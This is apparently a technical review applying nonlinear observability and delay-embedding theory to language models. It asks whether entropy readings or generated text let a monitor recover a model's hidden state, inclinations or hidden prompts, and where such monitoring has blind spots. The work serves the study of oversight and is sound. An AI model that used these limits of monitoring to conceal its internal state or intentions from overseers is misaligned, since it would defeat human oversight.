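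The rank test does not detect the problem. For x₃, a short calculation gives the determinant as 2σx₂² − 2(ρ − x₃)x₁², which is zero only on a surface, so nearly every state passes. The coefficient is even more misleading. Shaa and Guet compared 12 Lorenz signals, and x₃ had the highest median δ, about five times that of x₁, even though x₃ never identifies the wing and the sign of x₁ does. A good coefficient means that the signal separates neighbouring states, so it does not show whether the signal separates mirror states, which are far apart.

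An observer who has only the reconstruction may not discover that the original system is symmetric. *Equivariant differential embeddings* (2010) shows that a reconstruction from one signal and its derivatives preserves at most a twofold symmetry of a nonlinear system. Any richer symmetry is at least partly lost, even when the reconstruction is one-to-one.

### Blind regions

The signal x₁ distinguishes the wings but has a different weakness. Solving the Lorenz equations for the other two variables gives

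x₂ = x₁ + x₁′/σ

x₃ = ρ − (x₂′ + x₂)/x₁

The formula for x₃ divides by x₁, and the determinant is −σ²x₁, so three coordinates built from the signal cannot determine x₃ on the plane x₁ = 0. The state has to cross this plane whenever it moves from one wing of the attractor to the other.

As with Rössler's z, one more derivative helps. Where x₂ is not zero, the state is moving off the plane, and the third derivative of x₁ depends on x₃ again, so this part of the plane is a problem only for an observer who stops at three coordinates. But if x₁ and x₂ are both zero, they stay zero, and the signal is flat forever whatever the value of x₃. No number of derivatives can recover x₃ on this line.

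Some signals cannot reveal a system's full state, whatever state it is in. *Beyond Yes or No* (2026), a study of how to choose measurements in power systems, includes an output whose derivatives all depend on a single state variable. The observability matrix then has rank one at every state, and the other variables never affect the record. Recording an object's velocity fails to determine its position for the same reason, and the only solution is to measure something else.

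When a blind region covers only part of the state space, the harm depends on how much time the system spends near it. Shaa and Guet found that the Lorenz system spends about 4.8 per cent of its time within 0.5 of the plane x₁ = 0. In that strip, the median coefficient for x₁ was about 600 times lower than over the whole trajectory. The Rössler system, by contrast, spends most of its time near the plane where z is blind.

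### When small errors become large ones

A plane has no thickness, so a trajectory almost never lies exactly on a blind plane at the moment of a reading. Blind planes would therefore hardly matter if readings were perfect. But real readings contain errors, and near a blind plane the reconstruction divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies those errors and makes the region around the plane unusable too.

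In the Rössler system, x can be reconstructed from z, but the error is much larger when z is small. The formula for x contains z′/z, so an error of 0.001 in z′ causes an error of 0.0001 in x when z is 10. When z is 0.02, a typical value during the spiral, the same error in z′ causes an error of 0.05 in x, which is 500 times as large.

Montanari, Freitas and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the effect in *Functional observability and subspace reconstruction in nonlinear systems*. They simulated the Lorenz system, added a little random noise to x₁ and used the result to reconstruct all three variables. The error rose sharply each time x₁ approached zero. They also simulated the Hindmarsh–Rose model of a neuron and used a noisy record of its fast recovery current to reconstruct two other variables. The typical error was 0.024 for the voltage across the cell membrane and 0.40 for the slow adaptation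 current. Both reconstructions break down where the voltage variable is zero. Near that point, sensitivity to noise grows in inverse proportion to the voltage when reconstructing the voltage, and in inverse proportion to its square when reconstructing the adaptation current.

Is there a condition that keeps such errors within bounds? *Stabilizing Embedology* looks for delay embeddings F of M readings that satisfy

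ε₁ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(y)‖² / (M‖x − y‖²) ≤ ε₂

for every pair of different states x and y, with ε₁ above zero. The lower limit is the important one for noise, because it prevents distant states from having nearly identical readings. The main theorem covers signals drawn at random from a rich family. With high probability, such a signal satisfies the condition if a quantity called the stable rank, which measures how well signals from this family can observe the attractor through M readings, is large enough compared with the attractor's dimension. In fairly predictable systems the stable rank grows as M increases, so longer delay embeddings help. In highly unpredictable ones it is likely to level off quickly, and even very long delay embeddings may then be unstable.

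Shaa and Guet tested a harder task in which the observer doesn't know the equations. They recorded only the first variable of each system, smoothed the record, calculated its derivatives and fitted a formula for the third derivative as a ratio of two polynomials. The denominator is zero where the signal doesn't reveal the full state. They judged the formula by how many Lyapunov times it could predict the signal for. A Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

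Without noise, the method recovered the coefficients almost exactly. The best forecasts stayed accurate for the full test, which was 18.1 Lyapunov times for Lorenz and 7.1 for Rössler. Random noise with a standard deviation 15 per cent of the signal's cut this to 3.8 for Lorenz and 0.7 for Rössler. These were the best of 5,000 runs for each system, so typical runs did worse.

The noise also made the recovered equations inaccurate, with most coefficients wrong by 100% or more. For Lorenz, coefficient accuracy had almost no correlation with forecast length, so a model that predicts a signal well may still have the wrong equations. The observability coefficient also did not predict how the two systems compared. By that measure, x is a far better signal for Rössler than for Lorenz, but the noisy Rössler forecasts covered fewer Lyapunov times.

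### Choosing a signal without the equations

Observability coefficients require the system's equations, which experimenters seldom have. *Wasserstein Geometry of Information Loss in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that users of delay embeddings rarely check that the map from states to readings is one-to-one. Some methods try to judge a signal from the record alone. *Assessing observability of chaotic systems using Delay Differential Analysis* (2020) fits a delay differential equation to the record and judges the signal by the size of the remaining error. Aguirre and colleagues warn that such measures capture how complicated the reconstructed trajectory looks, which often but not always accompanies poor observability.

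In *Kolmogorov–Sinai entropies identify optimal observables for prediction and dynamics reconstruction*, Topel (2026) proposes ranking signals by Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, the rate at which a chaotic system produces new information. This entropy describes a process over time, unlike token entropy, which describes one distribution. For each signal, Topel estimates an upper bound on the entropy by adding the positive Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which neighbouring trajectories separate. By a theorem in the paper, signals with a smaller upper bound allow more accurate reconstruction.

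The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that the delay embeddings from all the signals are smooth, one-to-one copies of the same attractor. Such copies have the same Lyapunov exponents, so if the assumption holds exactly, all signals rank equally. Topel accepts this for clean, well-sampled data but expects the ranking to be useful when noise or limited data make the copies imperfect. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

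Topel trained neural networks to reconstruct the full state from each signal, then compared the ranking by entropy with the ranking by error, with mixed results. For 20 Lorenz signals without noise, there was no significant relationship. The rank correlation was 0.62 when the signal had 1,000 times the power of the noise, but it vanished with much more noise. For a model of a three-species food chain, the correlation was 0.62 without noise and disappeared at the 1,000-to-1 ratio. The correlation was strongest for a simulated chain molecule with 24 carbon atoms, where each signal was the distance from the first atom to another. It was 0.89 without noise and rose to 0.97 with added noise. Without noise, though, the choice of distance made only a modest difference to the average error, which was 0.109 nanometres for the worst-ranked distance and 0.094 for the best.

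### Recovering only the property that matters

So far we have discussed the whole state. Functional observability is a weaker property that concerns only a chosen function of the state, g(x). *On Functional Observability of Nonlinear Systems and the Design of Functional Observers* (Kravaris, 2025) defines it to mean that two different values of g cannot correspond to the same record.

Monitoring requires only this weaker condition, where g is the property being monitored. A proof that the whole internal state cannot be recovered from a signal does not rule out recovering g from it.

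The idea began with linear systems, and Montanari and colleagues extended it to nonlinear ones. They also give a rank test. Take the observability matrix, add the gradient of g as an extra row, and compare:

rank(O) = rank(O with the row ∇g added)

If the equality holds throughout a neighbourhood of a state, g is recoverable there. The extra row is then a linear combination of the others, so any small change in the state that does not change the signal or its derivatives does not change g either. For the object that moves at constant velocity, recording the velocity passes the test if g is the velocity and fails if g is the position.

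The Lorenz system with x₁ as its signal is more interesting. On the plane x₁ = 0, the observability matrix has rank 2, and an observer with three coordinates can't recover the full state. But the first two rows of the matrix are (1, 0, 0) and (−σ, σ, 0). Adding the first row to the second divided by σ gives (0, 1, 0), which is the gradient of x₂. The target x₂ therefore passes the test everywhere, and the formula is the one from before:

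x₂ = x₁ + x₁′/σ

Reconstructing x₂ does not require dividing by x₁. In simulations by Montanari and colleagues, the error in x₂ stayed small throughout, even though the same noise ruined the full reconstruction near the plane. The target x₃ fails the test on the plane.

A property can be recoverable even if the full state isn't recoverable anywhere. Montanari and colleagues construct a system in which x₁ and x₃ affect the signal only through the combination x₃/√x₁, so a record of the signal determines the combination but cannot separate the two variables. A second chaotic system in their study, the Cord system, combines a fast and a slow oscillation. They could recover the phase of the fast oscillation from one of the fast variables at nearly every state, but recovery of the slow phase was unreliable over a large part of the attractor. The slow current in the neuron model was also hard to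 recover. Montanari and colleagues suggest a link between the two cases but have no general theorem that slow quantities are hard to recover from fast signals.

Like the test for full observability, this one compares only neighbouring states, so it can miss a symmetry. In the Lorenz system with x₃ as the signal, the target x₂ passes at almost every state, but the signal cannot reveal the sign of x₂ because the mirror states (x₁, x₂, x₃) and (−x₁, −x₂, x₃) produce the same record. A signal with this symmetry can reveal only targets that share it, such as the product x₁x₂, which the third Lorenz equation gives as x₃′ + βx₃.

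*Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (2022) shows that the test is conclusive for linear systems, whether they pass or fail. For nonlinear systems, passing is sufficient for local recovery. Kravaris proves that the equality must hold wherever g is a smooth function of the signal and finitely many of its derivatives, so a failure rules out any such formula. Kravaris also designs estimators that run alongside a system and track g from the signal. In theory, their error shrinks to zero at a rate the designer chooses, even if the initial estimate is wrong.

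These results for nonlinear systems assume that the system receives no external inputs. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (2026) gives algebraic conditions for recovering a chosen function of the state when unknown inputs drive the system, but only for linear systems.

### A blind region as a warning of seizures

Montanari and colleagues applied their theory to the Epileptor, a mathematical model of epileptic seizures. Four of its five main variables produce fast oscillations and spikes. The fifth, called permittivity, changes slowly and determines how close the model is to a seizure. Doctors can't easily measure whatever corresponds to it in a patient, but they can record the brain's electrical activity with electrodes. The study examined whether the permittivity could be reconstructed from the sum of two of the fast variables, a signal that resembles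 such a recording.

They calculated how much the reconstruction magnifies small errors at each state. The factor was below 100 during seizures, around 10,000 in the normal state, and over 10 million at two points. One of these points was where the model passes from normal activity into a seizure, so the permittivity is hardest to recover from the signal when a warning would be most useful.

But an observer can find signs of the blind region in the record without knowing the equations. Near this region, different states give almost the same readings, so the delay embeddings are squeezed into fewer dimensions. Montanari and colleagues measured this by taking delay embeddings of five readings from a short moving window and calculating the smallest singular value of the resulting matrix. This value is close to zero when the embeddings nearly fit into fewer than five dimensions. In the simulation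 without noise, its correlation with the error factor was −0.96 on logarithmic scales. With random disturbances in the model and smoothing over time, the correlation was −0.82. The singular value stayed low in the normal state and rose sharply close to the start of a seizure.

They then calculated the same quantity for recordings from electrodes inside patients' skulls. It often fell before a seizure and rose sharply near the onset that experts had marked. They report this pattern in every patient, but they did no thorough statistical analysis and give no false-alarm rate. Nobody has the equations for a patient's brain, so the recordings can't confirm that a blind region caused the pattern. The simulations are firmer evidence that a signal can give a warning without revealing the value of the variable behind it.

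A simpler remedy in the model is to record the two fast variables separately instead of recording their sum. The observer can then recover the whole state anywhere on the attractor without extreme magnification of errors. Montanari and colleagues therefore suggest separating the oscillations from the spikes in a patient's recording before estimating the permittivity.

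## Whether text generation meets the theorems' conditions

Researchers have the complete rules of an open language model and can compute its internal state at every step, as they can for the Lorenz system. They can therefore check the conditions of the delay embedding theorems one by one. In the table, "design" means that the answer follows directly from how the software works, and "inference" means that it rests on a further argument, which a proof or an experiment could still overturn.

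| Condition | Does text generation meet it? | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The states form a fixed, bounded set | Only if the text has a maximum length, because the state grows with every token | Design |
| The present state determines the next one | Only if the software always picks the likeliest token and nobody else adds text | Design |
| Different states never merge | Yes, until the oldest tokens drop out of the context, because deleting the newest token gives back the previous context | Design |
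| Few states soon return to themselves | Yes, because a growing context never repeats | Design |
| The signal is smooth | Yes for exact entropy, no for rounded entropy | Design |
| The signal is not one of the exceptions | Probably, in exact arithmetic, but near-exceptions are common | Inference |
| The record is long enough to learn from | Not for a single answer | Inference |

### A state that grows with every token

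Takens's theorem describes a state with a fixed number of values, d. A model's state includes the keys and values of all tokens so far, so it grows with each token. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats generation as a Markov chain whose state is the whole context. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current state and chance. The context never returns to an earlier value, so claims about loops or attractors in generated text can only concern the most recent tokens.

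Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) found in *Chaos in reason* that the vector for the newest token is a poor substitute for the whole state. Distances between single vectors were noisy and corresponded poorly to differences in meaning, so the researchers compared windows of successive vectors instead.

The number of readings the theorems require depends on how the dimension of the model's state, d, is counted. If the 28,672 numbers that Qwen2.5-7B stores per token could vary freely, each new token would raise the required number of readings, 2d + 1, by 57,344, while the monitor would receive only one more entropy value. This count is far too pessimistic, because the tokens determine the stored numbers. With a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, there are finitely many contexts and therefore finitely many states. A finite set has dimension zero, so by the theorem of Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli,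 a single reading of almost any signal is enough. But that result assumes the monitor can read one number with unlimited precision.

### Sampled tokens and user messages

Sampled tokens are forcing, or input from outside the system, and so is any text that people or other programs add. The theorem of Stark and colleagues covers such input only if it is known, which it is when a monitor logs the text. A monitor with a complete log and the model's weights can rerun the model instead of reconstructing its state from entropy. Without the weights, reconstruction is harder because the monitor can't compute which entropy readings correspond to which internal states for that text.

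A monitor that logs only entropy doesn't record the forcing. Without that record, random influences can give different starting states the same delay embedding, as Garcia, Perea Durán and colleagues (2026) point out in *From the Stochastic Embedding Sufficiency Theorem to a Superspace Diffusion Framework*.

The entropy readings may still reveal which tokens the software drew. Suppose the monitor has the model's weights and the conversation up to some point, and the next token is either "comply" or "refuse". It can run the model on both. If the entropy at the next step is 1.87 nats after "comply" and 0.41 after "refuse", a recorded value of 0.41 shows that the software drew "refuse". The monitor can then repeat this for the following token. The procedure fails if the monitor doesn't have the start of the conversation.

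### A single answer is a short transient

The theorems apply to any state in the set, so they don't require an attractor. But a long run on an attractor keeps returning close to the same states, so an observer can learn from the record what usually follows a given pattern.

An answer of 300 tokens starts from a new prompt, goes through its subject once and stops. It yields 288 overlapping delay embeddings of 13 readings each, whereas the turbulence record that Takens cites has 8,192 readings. A monitor can pool the records of many answers, but it then learns what different conversations have in common, a statistical task that the theorems don't cover.

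Repetition loops are the closest thing to an attractor in generated text. Farid found that in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of open models, a loop becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts, until the effect levels off. A model in a loop has usually stopped producing anything useful, so this is rarely the state a safety monitor is meant to detect.

### Rounded and truncated readings

None of the theorems covers a signal with finitely many values, and every entropy that software reports is such a signal. Many interfaces also cut off the distribution. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), DeepSeek's interface returned only the top 20 log-probabilities, like OpenAI's. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) deals with the missing tail by treating it as one extra token whose probability q is whatever the top k tokens leave over:

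Ĥ = −Σ p(v) ln p(v) − q ln q, with the sum over the top k tokens

This estimate is never higher than the full entropy. In the worst case for Qwen2.5-7B, a 5 per cent tail contributes 0.75 nats, of which the extra term recovers only 0.15.

Rounding also happens inside the model. Jaca and colleagues ran their model in 16-bit arithmetic and shifted an input vector by smaller and smaller amounts. The resulting differences in later layers shrank in proportion but stopped at about 0.0005, the gap between neighbouring 16-bit numbers in the range where most activations lay. Smaller differences are lost to rounding error, so they can't reliably affect any output signal.

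### Whether later tokens break the symmetry of entropy

A single entropy value stays the same when two tokens swap probabilities. Later values would also fail to distinguish the two cases, as with x₃ in the Lorenz system, only if text generation preserved this symmetry. Swapping the two tokens everywhere in the context would then have to swap their probabilities at every later step and change nothing else.

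A trained model almost certainly has no exact symmetry of this kind, although an engineer could build one in by hand. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two vocabulary items with identical input vectors, so that contexts differing only in those items produce identical internal states. With random initial weights, the probability of such a coincidence is zero. "Comply" and "refuse" also lead to different kinds of text. Instructions involve many open choices, while refusals often use stock phrases, so their token entropies will usually differ.

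Later readings can therefore help distinguish cases that initially gave the same reading, but mostly by revealing which word the software drew. In case A the model gives "comply" a probability of 0.9, and in case B it gives "refuse" 0.9. Suppose the two cases are equally common and the later readings reveal the drawn word perfectly. A monitor that reports A after "comply" and B after "refuse" is right 90 per cent of the time. It is wrong the other 10 per cent of the time, when the software draws the less likely word. These errors don't matter if the monitor is only meant to detect what the model did, but they do matter if it is meant to detect an inclination that the text doesn't express.

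The later readings may contain some information about that too. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found that when transformers are trained on sequences from processes with hidden states, the residual stream linearly represents the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far. In *Building the science of predictive systems for AI safety* (2024), Shai adds that these representations contain information about the entire future, not just the next token. Two internal states with the same next-token distribution can therefore lead to different distributions later, which gives a monitor another chance to tell them apart.

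Two texts can differ in an important way and still have almost the same entropies. Suppose a model copies a bank account number into a payment form, and the number ends in either 17 or 71. The model is almost certain of each digit, so the entropies are close to zero in both cases, and the rest of the text is the same. The last two digits determine who gets the money, but the entropy record would probably not show which ones the model copied.

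Entropy also adds up different kinds of uncertainty. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) divides the vocabulary into scaffolding (connectives, discourse markers and formatting) and content. If scaffolding has total probability s, the standard rule for combining entropies gives

H = h(s) + s·H₁ + (1 − s)·H₂

where h(s) is the uncertainty about which group comes next, H₁ is the entropy within scaffolding and H₂ the entropy within content. The paper constructs two positions in a chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer. At one, the content is nearly decided and H₂ is 0.08 nats. At the other, the content is still open and H₂ is 1.34 nats. Yet both positions would have a total entropy of 1.43 nats if, for example, s were 0.5 and H₁ 1.40 at the first, and s were 0.02 and H₁ 1.00 at the second.

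Measurements on real reasoning text support the same conclusion. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most tokens used to plan the solution have high entropy, but fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens are used for planning. Many of the others reflect a choice of wording. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", which can split the probability at a position even when no real decision depends on which one is chosen.

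### How many cases one entropy value can separate

Cases A and B have exactly the same entropy because someone chose the numbers that way. Nikolaou and colleagues proved a result about hidden vectors that is closely related to whether two contexts in a real model could have exactly equal entropy. It applies to transformers whose components are all real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, and whose initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. After any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes below 1, different contexts give different final-layer vectors at the last token, with probability one.

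Their proof treats the distance between two such vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because this function is analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that gives the two contexts different vectors. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one. The same holds after training, because training can't map a region with volume into a set without volume. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result from hidden vectors to next-token distributions.

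Neither paper extends its result to entropy, but the same argument appears to work. It needs one choice of weights that gives the two contexts different entropies. If the output matrix is independent of the table of input vectors, we can choose weights for which the final normalised vectors of the two contexts point along different lines. We can then set every row of the output matrix to zero except one, which we choose to be perpendicular to the first vector but not to the second. The first context then gives equal logits and the maximum entropy, while the second gives a lower entropy. If this sketch holds, different contexts almost always have different exact entropies, so one exact value would identify the whole context.

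Real entropy readings have limited precision. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, entropy ranges from 0 to 11.92 nats, so at a resolution of 0.0001 nats there are about 119,000 possible readings, fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. One reading therefore can't distinguish every possible last token, even if the monitor knows everything before it.

The readings that occur are also concentrated at low values. In two collections of mathematical reasoning, *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that only 0.5 per cent of tokens have an entropy above about 1.6. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) finds that the 60 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total. If the threshold of 1.6 is in nats, nearly all readings take one of about 16,000 values. Even if those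 values were equally common, a random set of 150 contexts would have about a 50 per cent chance of containing two with the same reading.

Contexts are much easier to distinguish by their hidden vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer they tested, using a collision threshold of 0.000001. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart.

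A series of entropy values can carry far more information than a single value. Thirteen readings with 16,000 possible values each allow more than 10⁵⁴ combinations, and a yes-or-no property requires only two, so the number of combinations alone doesn't rule out recovering the property. It is hard to work out what a given combination means, because contexts with almost the same readings can have opposite answers for that property. A small error in a reading may then reverse the answer.

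One way to decode the readings would be to search for the context that produced them. This is practical for hidden vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that takes the vectors at every position and recovers the prompt one token at a time, trying candidates until one reproduces the recorded vector. It needs at most one pass through the vocabulary per token. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 20-token prompts without error in an average of 28 seconds.

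If the entropy record starts only when the model begins to answer, searching for the context that produced it is infeasible. The first reading depends on the entire prompt, and there are more than 10¹⁰³ possible prompts of 20 tokens. The monitor could instead learn from labelled examples which patterns usually accompany the target property. It would then not need to identify the context, but it would lose the guarantee, because the property may not have a recognisable pattern.

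### The dimension of a model's predictions

The theorems require fewer readings when the states lie on a set of low dimension. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, measured a related quantity for language models, the correlation dimension of their next-token predictions. They had models read existing texts and recorded the full vector of next-token log-probabilities at every token. They then calculated the fraction of all pairs of vectors that were closer together than a distance ε. If this fraction grows like ε to the power d when ε is small, d is the correlation dimension.

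For 60 long articles from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, the average dimension settled near 6.5 as models became better at predicting the text. Books in eight languages averaged between 5.4 and 6.4, and source code in C, Java and Python averaged about 5. Single articles varied widely, from 3.3 to 8.3 with Qwen2.5-32B. The dimension rose from about 3 to about 8 as the visible context grew to 32 tokens, then fell back towards 6.5 with longer contexts.

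They also tried a form of delay embedding, joining three or five successive log-probability vectors into one, but the slope at small distances hardly changed. They conclude that a single vector already contains information beyond the next token and is enough to estimate the dimension. They warn that noise often overwhelms delay embeddings of systems as random and high-dimensional as language models.

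The measurements don't show that 13 entropy values (2 × 6 + 1) determine the model's state. The dimension of 6 belongs to the log-probability vectors, which the model computes from its final vector alone. These log-probabilities may carry no trace of anything the model computed in an earlier layer and has not yet used. Smoothly computing one set of vectors from another can lower the dimension but can't raise it, so the internal states may have a much higher dimension than 6. The measured 6 is also a correlation dimension, which can be lower than the box-counting dimension that the theorem uses.

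The log-probability vectors don't evolve by a rule of their own either, because the next vector depends on the stored keys and values and on the next token, which in these experiments came from a text the model hadn't written. Each vector that Du and Tanaka-Ishii joined together also had at least tens of thousands of numbers, so we can't draw conclusions about a list of 13 entropies from their result.

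Even if 13 entropy values were enough to locate the model's state in six dimensions, a monitor could still fail to detect whether the model takes its own statement to be false. The correlation dimension describes the variation that accounts for most of the distance between vectors, and this property might shift the vectors by less than the reconstruction error.

The dimension itself may be more useful as a warning sign. Du and Tanaka-Ishii noticed that models disagreed most about an article on process theism, which contains a long list of little-known scholars. When they asked seven models to continue the list, the two with a dimension above 6 on this article recalled several correct names, while the five below 5 mostly invented names. But this is a single article, and a low dimension can have other causes. An article on the prisoner's dilemma had the lowest dimension of all 60 for both Qwen2.5-7B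 and Qwen2.5-32B.

### Chaos and recurrence in hidden vectors

Jaca and colleagues studied the internal state more directly, in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They had it always choose the most likely token, which removes chance from token selection. They then made tiny random changes to the prompt's input vectors and compared pairs of runs. In about 90 per cent of pairs, both runs at first produced the same tokens, and only their hidden vectors differed. Eventually that difference led the runs to choose different tokens, and they quickly diverged.

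Until that point, the two runs produced identical text. Their entropies must also have been close, though the study didn't compare them. So an internal difference that will later change the answer can exist for many tokens with little or no outward sign. Sensitivity also helps an observer, because it eventually makes a tiny difference visible, though by then it may be too late to intervene.

The study also limited how far back the model could attend. With intermediate limits, the altered prompt passed out of range before it had changed any token, and the runs never separated. The runs separated after a delay when the limits were long. This supports treating all the context the model can attend to as the state, because an early difference can stay in the stored keys and values until it changes a token.

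It is less certain that the model is chaotic in the strict sense. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially on average, but here they grew in sudden jumps, and exponential curves usually fitted poorly. Chaos alone would not rule out reconstruction, since the Lorenz system is chaotic and a record of x₁ still identifies its state almost everywhere.

Jaca and colleagues also looked for recurrences, moments when the hidden vector returns close to an earlier value. In the last layer, the trajectory often ran alongside an earlier stretch of itself for a while before leaving it. First-layer vectors looked much more like random noise. The last-layer vectors also showed the scaling of a low-dimensional set, but sampling at a temperature of 0.6 disrupted that scaling. The disruption is some of the most direct evidence that forcing matters in practice. Jaca and colleagues don't treat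 their dimension estimates as precise, because the values depended on how they measured distance.

*Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026) looks for recurrence in text. It cuts the output of long runs into 1,000-character pieces and uses a separate model to turn each piece into a vector. The recurrences it finds show that a run returns to similar subject matter, but they give no direct evidence about the generating model's internal state.

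### Sequence models that learn delay embeddings

A language model can also be the observer. In *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024) trained small networks to predict the next value of one Lorenz variable from a noisy record of its past. Some were single-layer transformers, and others were linear recurrent units, which update a fixed-size memory at each step. The networks were never given the other two variables. The researchers then trained separate decoders to read those variables from the networks' activations.

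Both the recurrent networks and the transformers learned to reconstruct the hidden variables. The recurrent networks were better at it even before training, and the transformers gradually narrowed the gap. Networks that predicted the signal more accurately also tended to contain more information about the hidden variables, with a correlation of 0.76 when a small neural network decoded those variables. Training also helped determine how much of the past to use, which the theorems leave open. In a noisy record, using too few readings amplifies the noise, while using too many folds the reconstructed attractor into a shape that is hard to model.

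A monitor could use the same approach and train a sequence model on entropy records instead of choosing a delay embedding by hand. But the Lorenz experiment had advantages that text generation lacks. The system has three variables and no forcing, and it stays on one attractor. The networks trained on 2,000 runs, and the signal x₁ distinguishes the attractor's two wings. The decoders also needed the true values of the hidden variables for training. A monitor would likewise need many conversations in which the target property was already known, and even then it could only learn from the information in the entropy record.

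## What has been proved and tested about hidden prompts and hidden memory

Most users of a language model see its text but not its entropy values. In *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025) examine whether the text determines the model's state. They define the state as the context window, the recent tokens the model can attend to. They prove that in ordinary text generation the text eventually determines the whole window, and that in some other designs it never does.

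The work started from a partly joking question about whether language models can have feelings. A 2024 version, *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, defines "feelings" as sequences of internal states that the output doesn't reveal, and explicitly does not claim that the models are sentient.

### When the text determines the window

Let x(t) be the c tokens in the window at step t. Liu and colleagues describe text generation with three equations:

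y(t) = φ(x(t))

u(t) = π(y(t))

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + b u(t)

The language model φ turns the window into scores y, one per vocabulary token, which correspond to the logits. The rule π picks the next token u from these scores. The matrix A then moves the tokens in the window one place left, pushing out the oldest, and b puts the new token in the free place on the right. The record is the text, u(0), u(1), u(2) and so on.

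Observability requires the text to determine the initial window. Liu and colleagues also consider reconstructibility, which only requires the text to determine the current window. Their first theorem states that, for any deterministic φ and π, the text after t steps determines the last t tokens of the current window, and the entire window once t is at least c.

The proof works by tracking each token through the window. The rightmost place at step t holds u(t − 1), by the third equation. The token to its left was the newest one step earlier, so it is u(t − 2), and so on back to u(0). All of these tokens are in the text, and after c steps they fill the window. For example, if a three-place window starts with unknown tokens and the model emits "Paris", "is" and "large", the window then contains only those three tokens.

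The proof uses no property of φ, so it applies equally to a model that doesn't use its window and to one that plans a hundred tokens ahead. It also applies when software draws tokens at random, because it depends only on which tokens came out. The theorem therefore doesn't show what the model computes from the window.

The theorem is also of limited use for a single answer. GPT-2's window holds 1,024 tokens and those of recent models hold far more, so most answers end long before they push the prompt out. This matters when the prompt includes text the user can't see, such as the system prompt that operators often add. A user who wrote the whole prompt knows every token in the window from the start.

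### Designs in which the text reveals nothing

The second theorem is about models that feed back a vector instead of a token. The new entry in the window is K y(t), where K is a fixed matrix, so it can take a continuous range of values. Liu and colleagues prove that for some choices of K and φ, the text determines neither the initial window nor the present one.

They prove it by constructing such a model. They choose φ and K so that the contents of the window always stay inside a bounded region that also contains every possible token prompt. They then make the visible output the same everywhere in that region. The state can keep changing, but the user sees the same output at every step, whatever the prompt. This constant output can't reveal any property that differs between prompts, so functional observability fails along with observability.

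The construction needs one rule for what the model feeds back into itself and another for what it shows the user, although the equations use π for both. The resulting model is useless because its visible output never changes. The theorem therefore shows that feeding back vectors removes the guarantee, but not that a useful model of this kind would conceal its state.

### Experiments on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B

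To test real models, Liu and colleagues added one hidden place, x₀, in front of the user's prompt. Its content follows the rule

x₀(t + 1) = h(x₀(t)) + g(y(t))

where h determines what it keeps from its previous content and g what it takes from the model's latest scores. They tried four versions:

- **A fixed token**, like a system prompt one token long.
- **A fixed vector** that matches no token. They made these by averaging the input vectors of ten random tokens.
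- **A one-step memory**, which holds a weighted mix of the input vectors of the m likeliest tokens from the previous step. The user knows its initial content but not m, which is between 1 and 20.
- **A long memory**, which averages each new mix with the old content in equal parts, so that traces of earlier steps fade but never quite disappear.

The models generated up to 100 tokens in response to sentences from a collection of film reviews, always choosing the most likely token. For each version, the researchers looked for the largest group of hidden settings that produced identical text.

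| Hidden content | Settings compared | Largest group with identical text, GPT-2 | Largest group with identical text, LLaMA-2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed token | 100 | 35% | 20% |
| Fixed vector | 100 | 70% | 15% |
| One-step memory | 20 | 80% | 30% |

Users also could not identify the setting from the text in the long-memory version. With a fixed token in GPT-2, a user could read 100 tokens and still be left with 35 possible hidden prompts.

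These percentages probably don't carry over to commercial systems. A single hidden token has little influence on the text compared with a system prompt of several hundred words. GPT-2 also tends to repeat itself when it always picks the most likely token, and repetition makes different states look alike. In one published example, the model kept repeating the same sentence for every m from 3 to 19.

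The user's question also matters. Liu and colleagues used gradient descent to find a question for GPT-2 that made the next-token distributions for different hidden tokens as different as possible. With 1,000 hidden tokens, this question cut the largest group to about ten tokens, or 1 per cent. It did much better than questions written by hand, but it was made of continuous vectors, so nobody could type it. It also helped to distinguish fixed hidden vectors, but worked less well on the memory versions.

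Liu and colleagues also showed that two states can produce the same text for a while and then diverge, so harmless output so far does not guarantee that later output will be harmless.

### Where the information is lost

Different hidden prompts almost always led to different scores y, even when the text was the same. The software therefore lost the information that distinguished them when it kept only the most likely token from each distribution. Output signals are computed before that step, so entropy might distinguish hidden prompts that produce the same text, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this. A monitor with access to the model's weights could check each of the 100 candidate prompts against the recorded entropies, but this would only work if the true prompt was among them.

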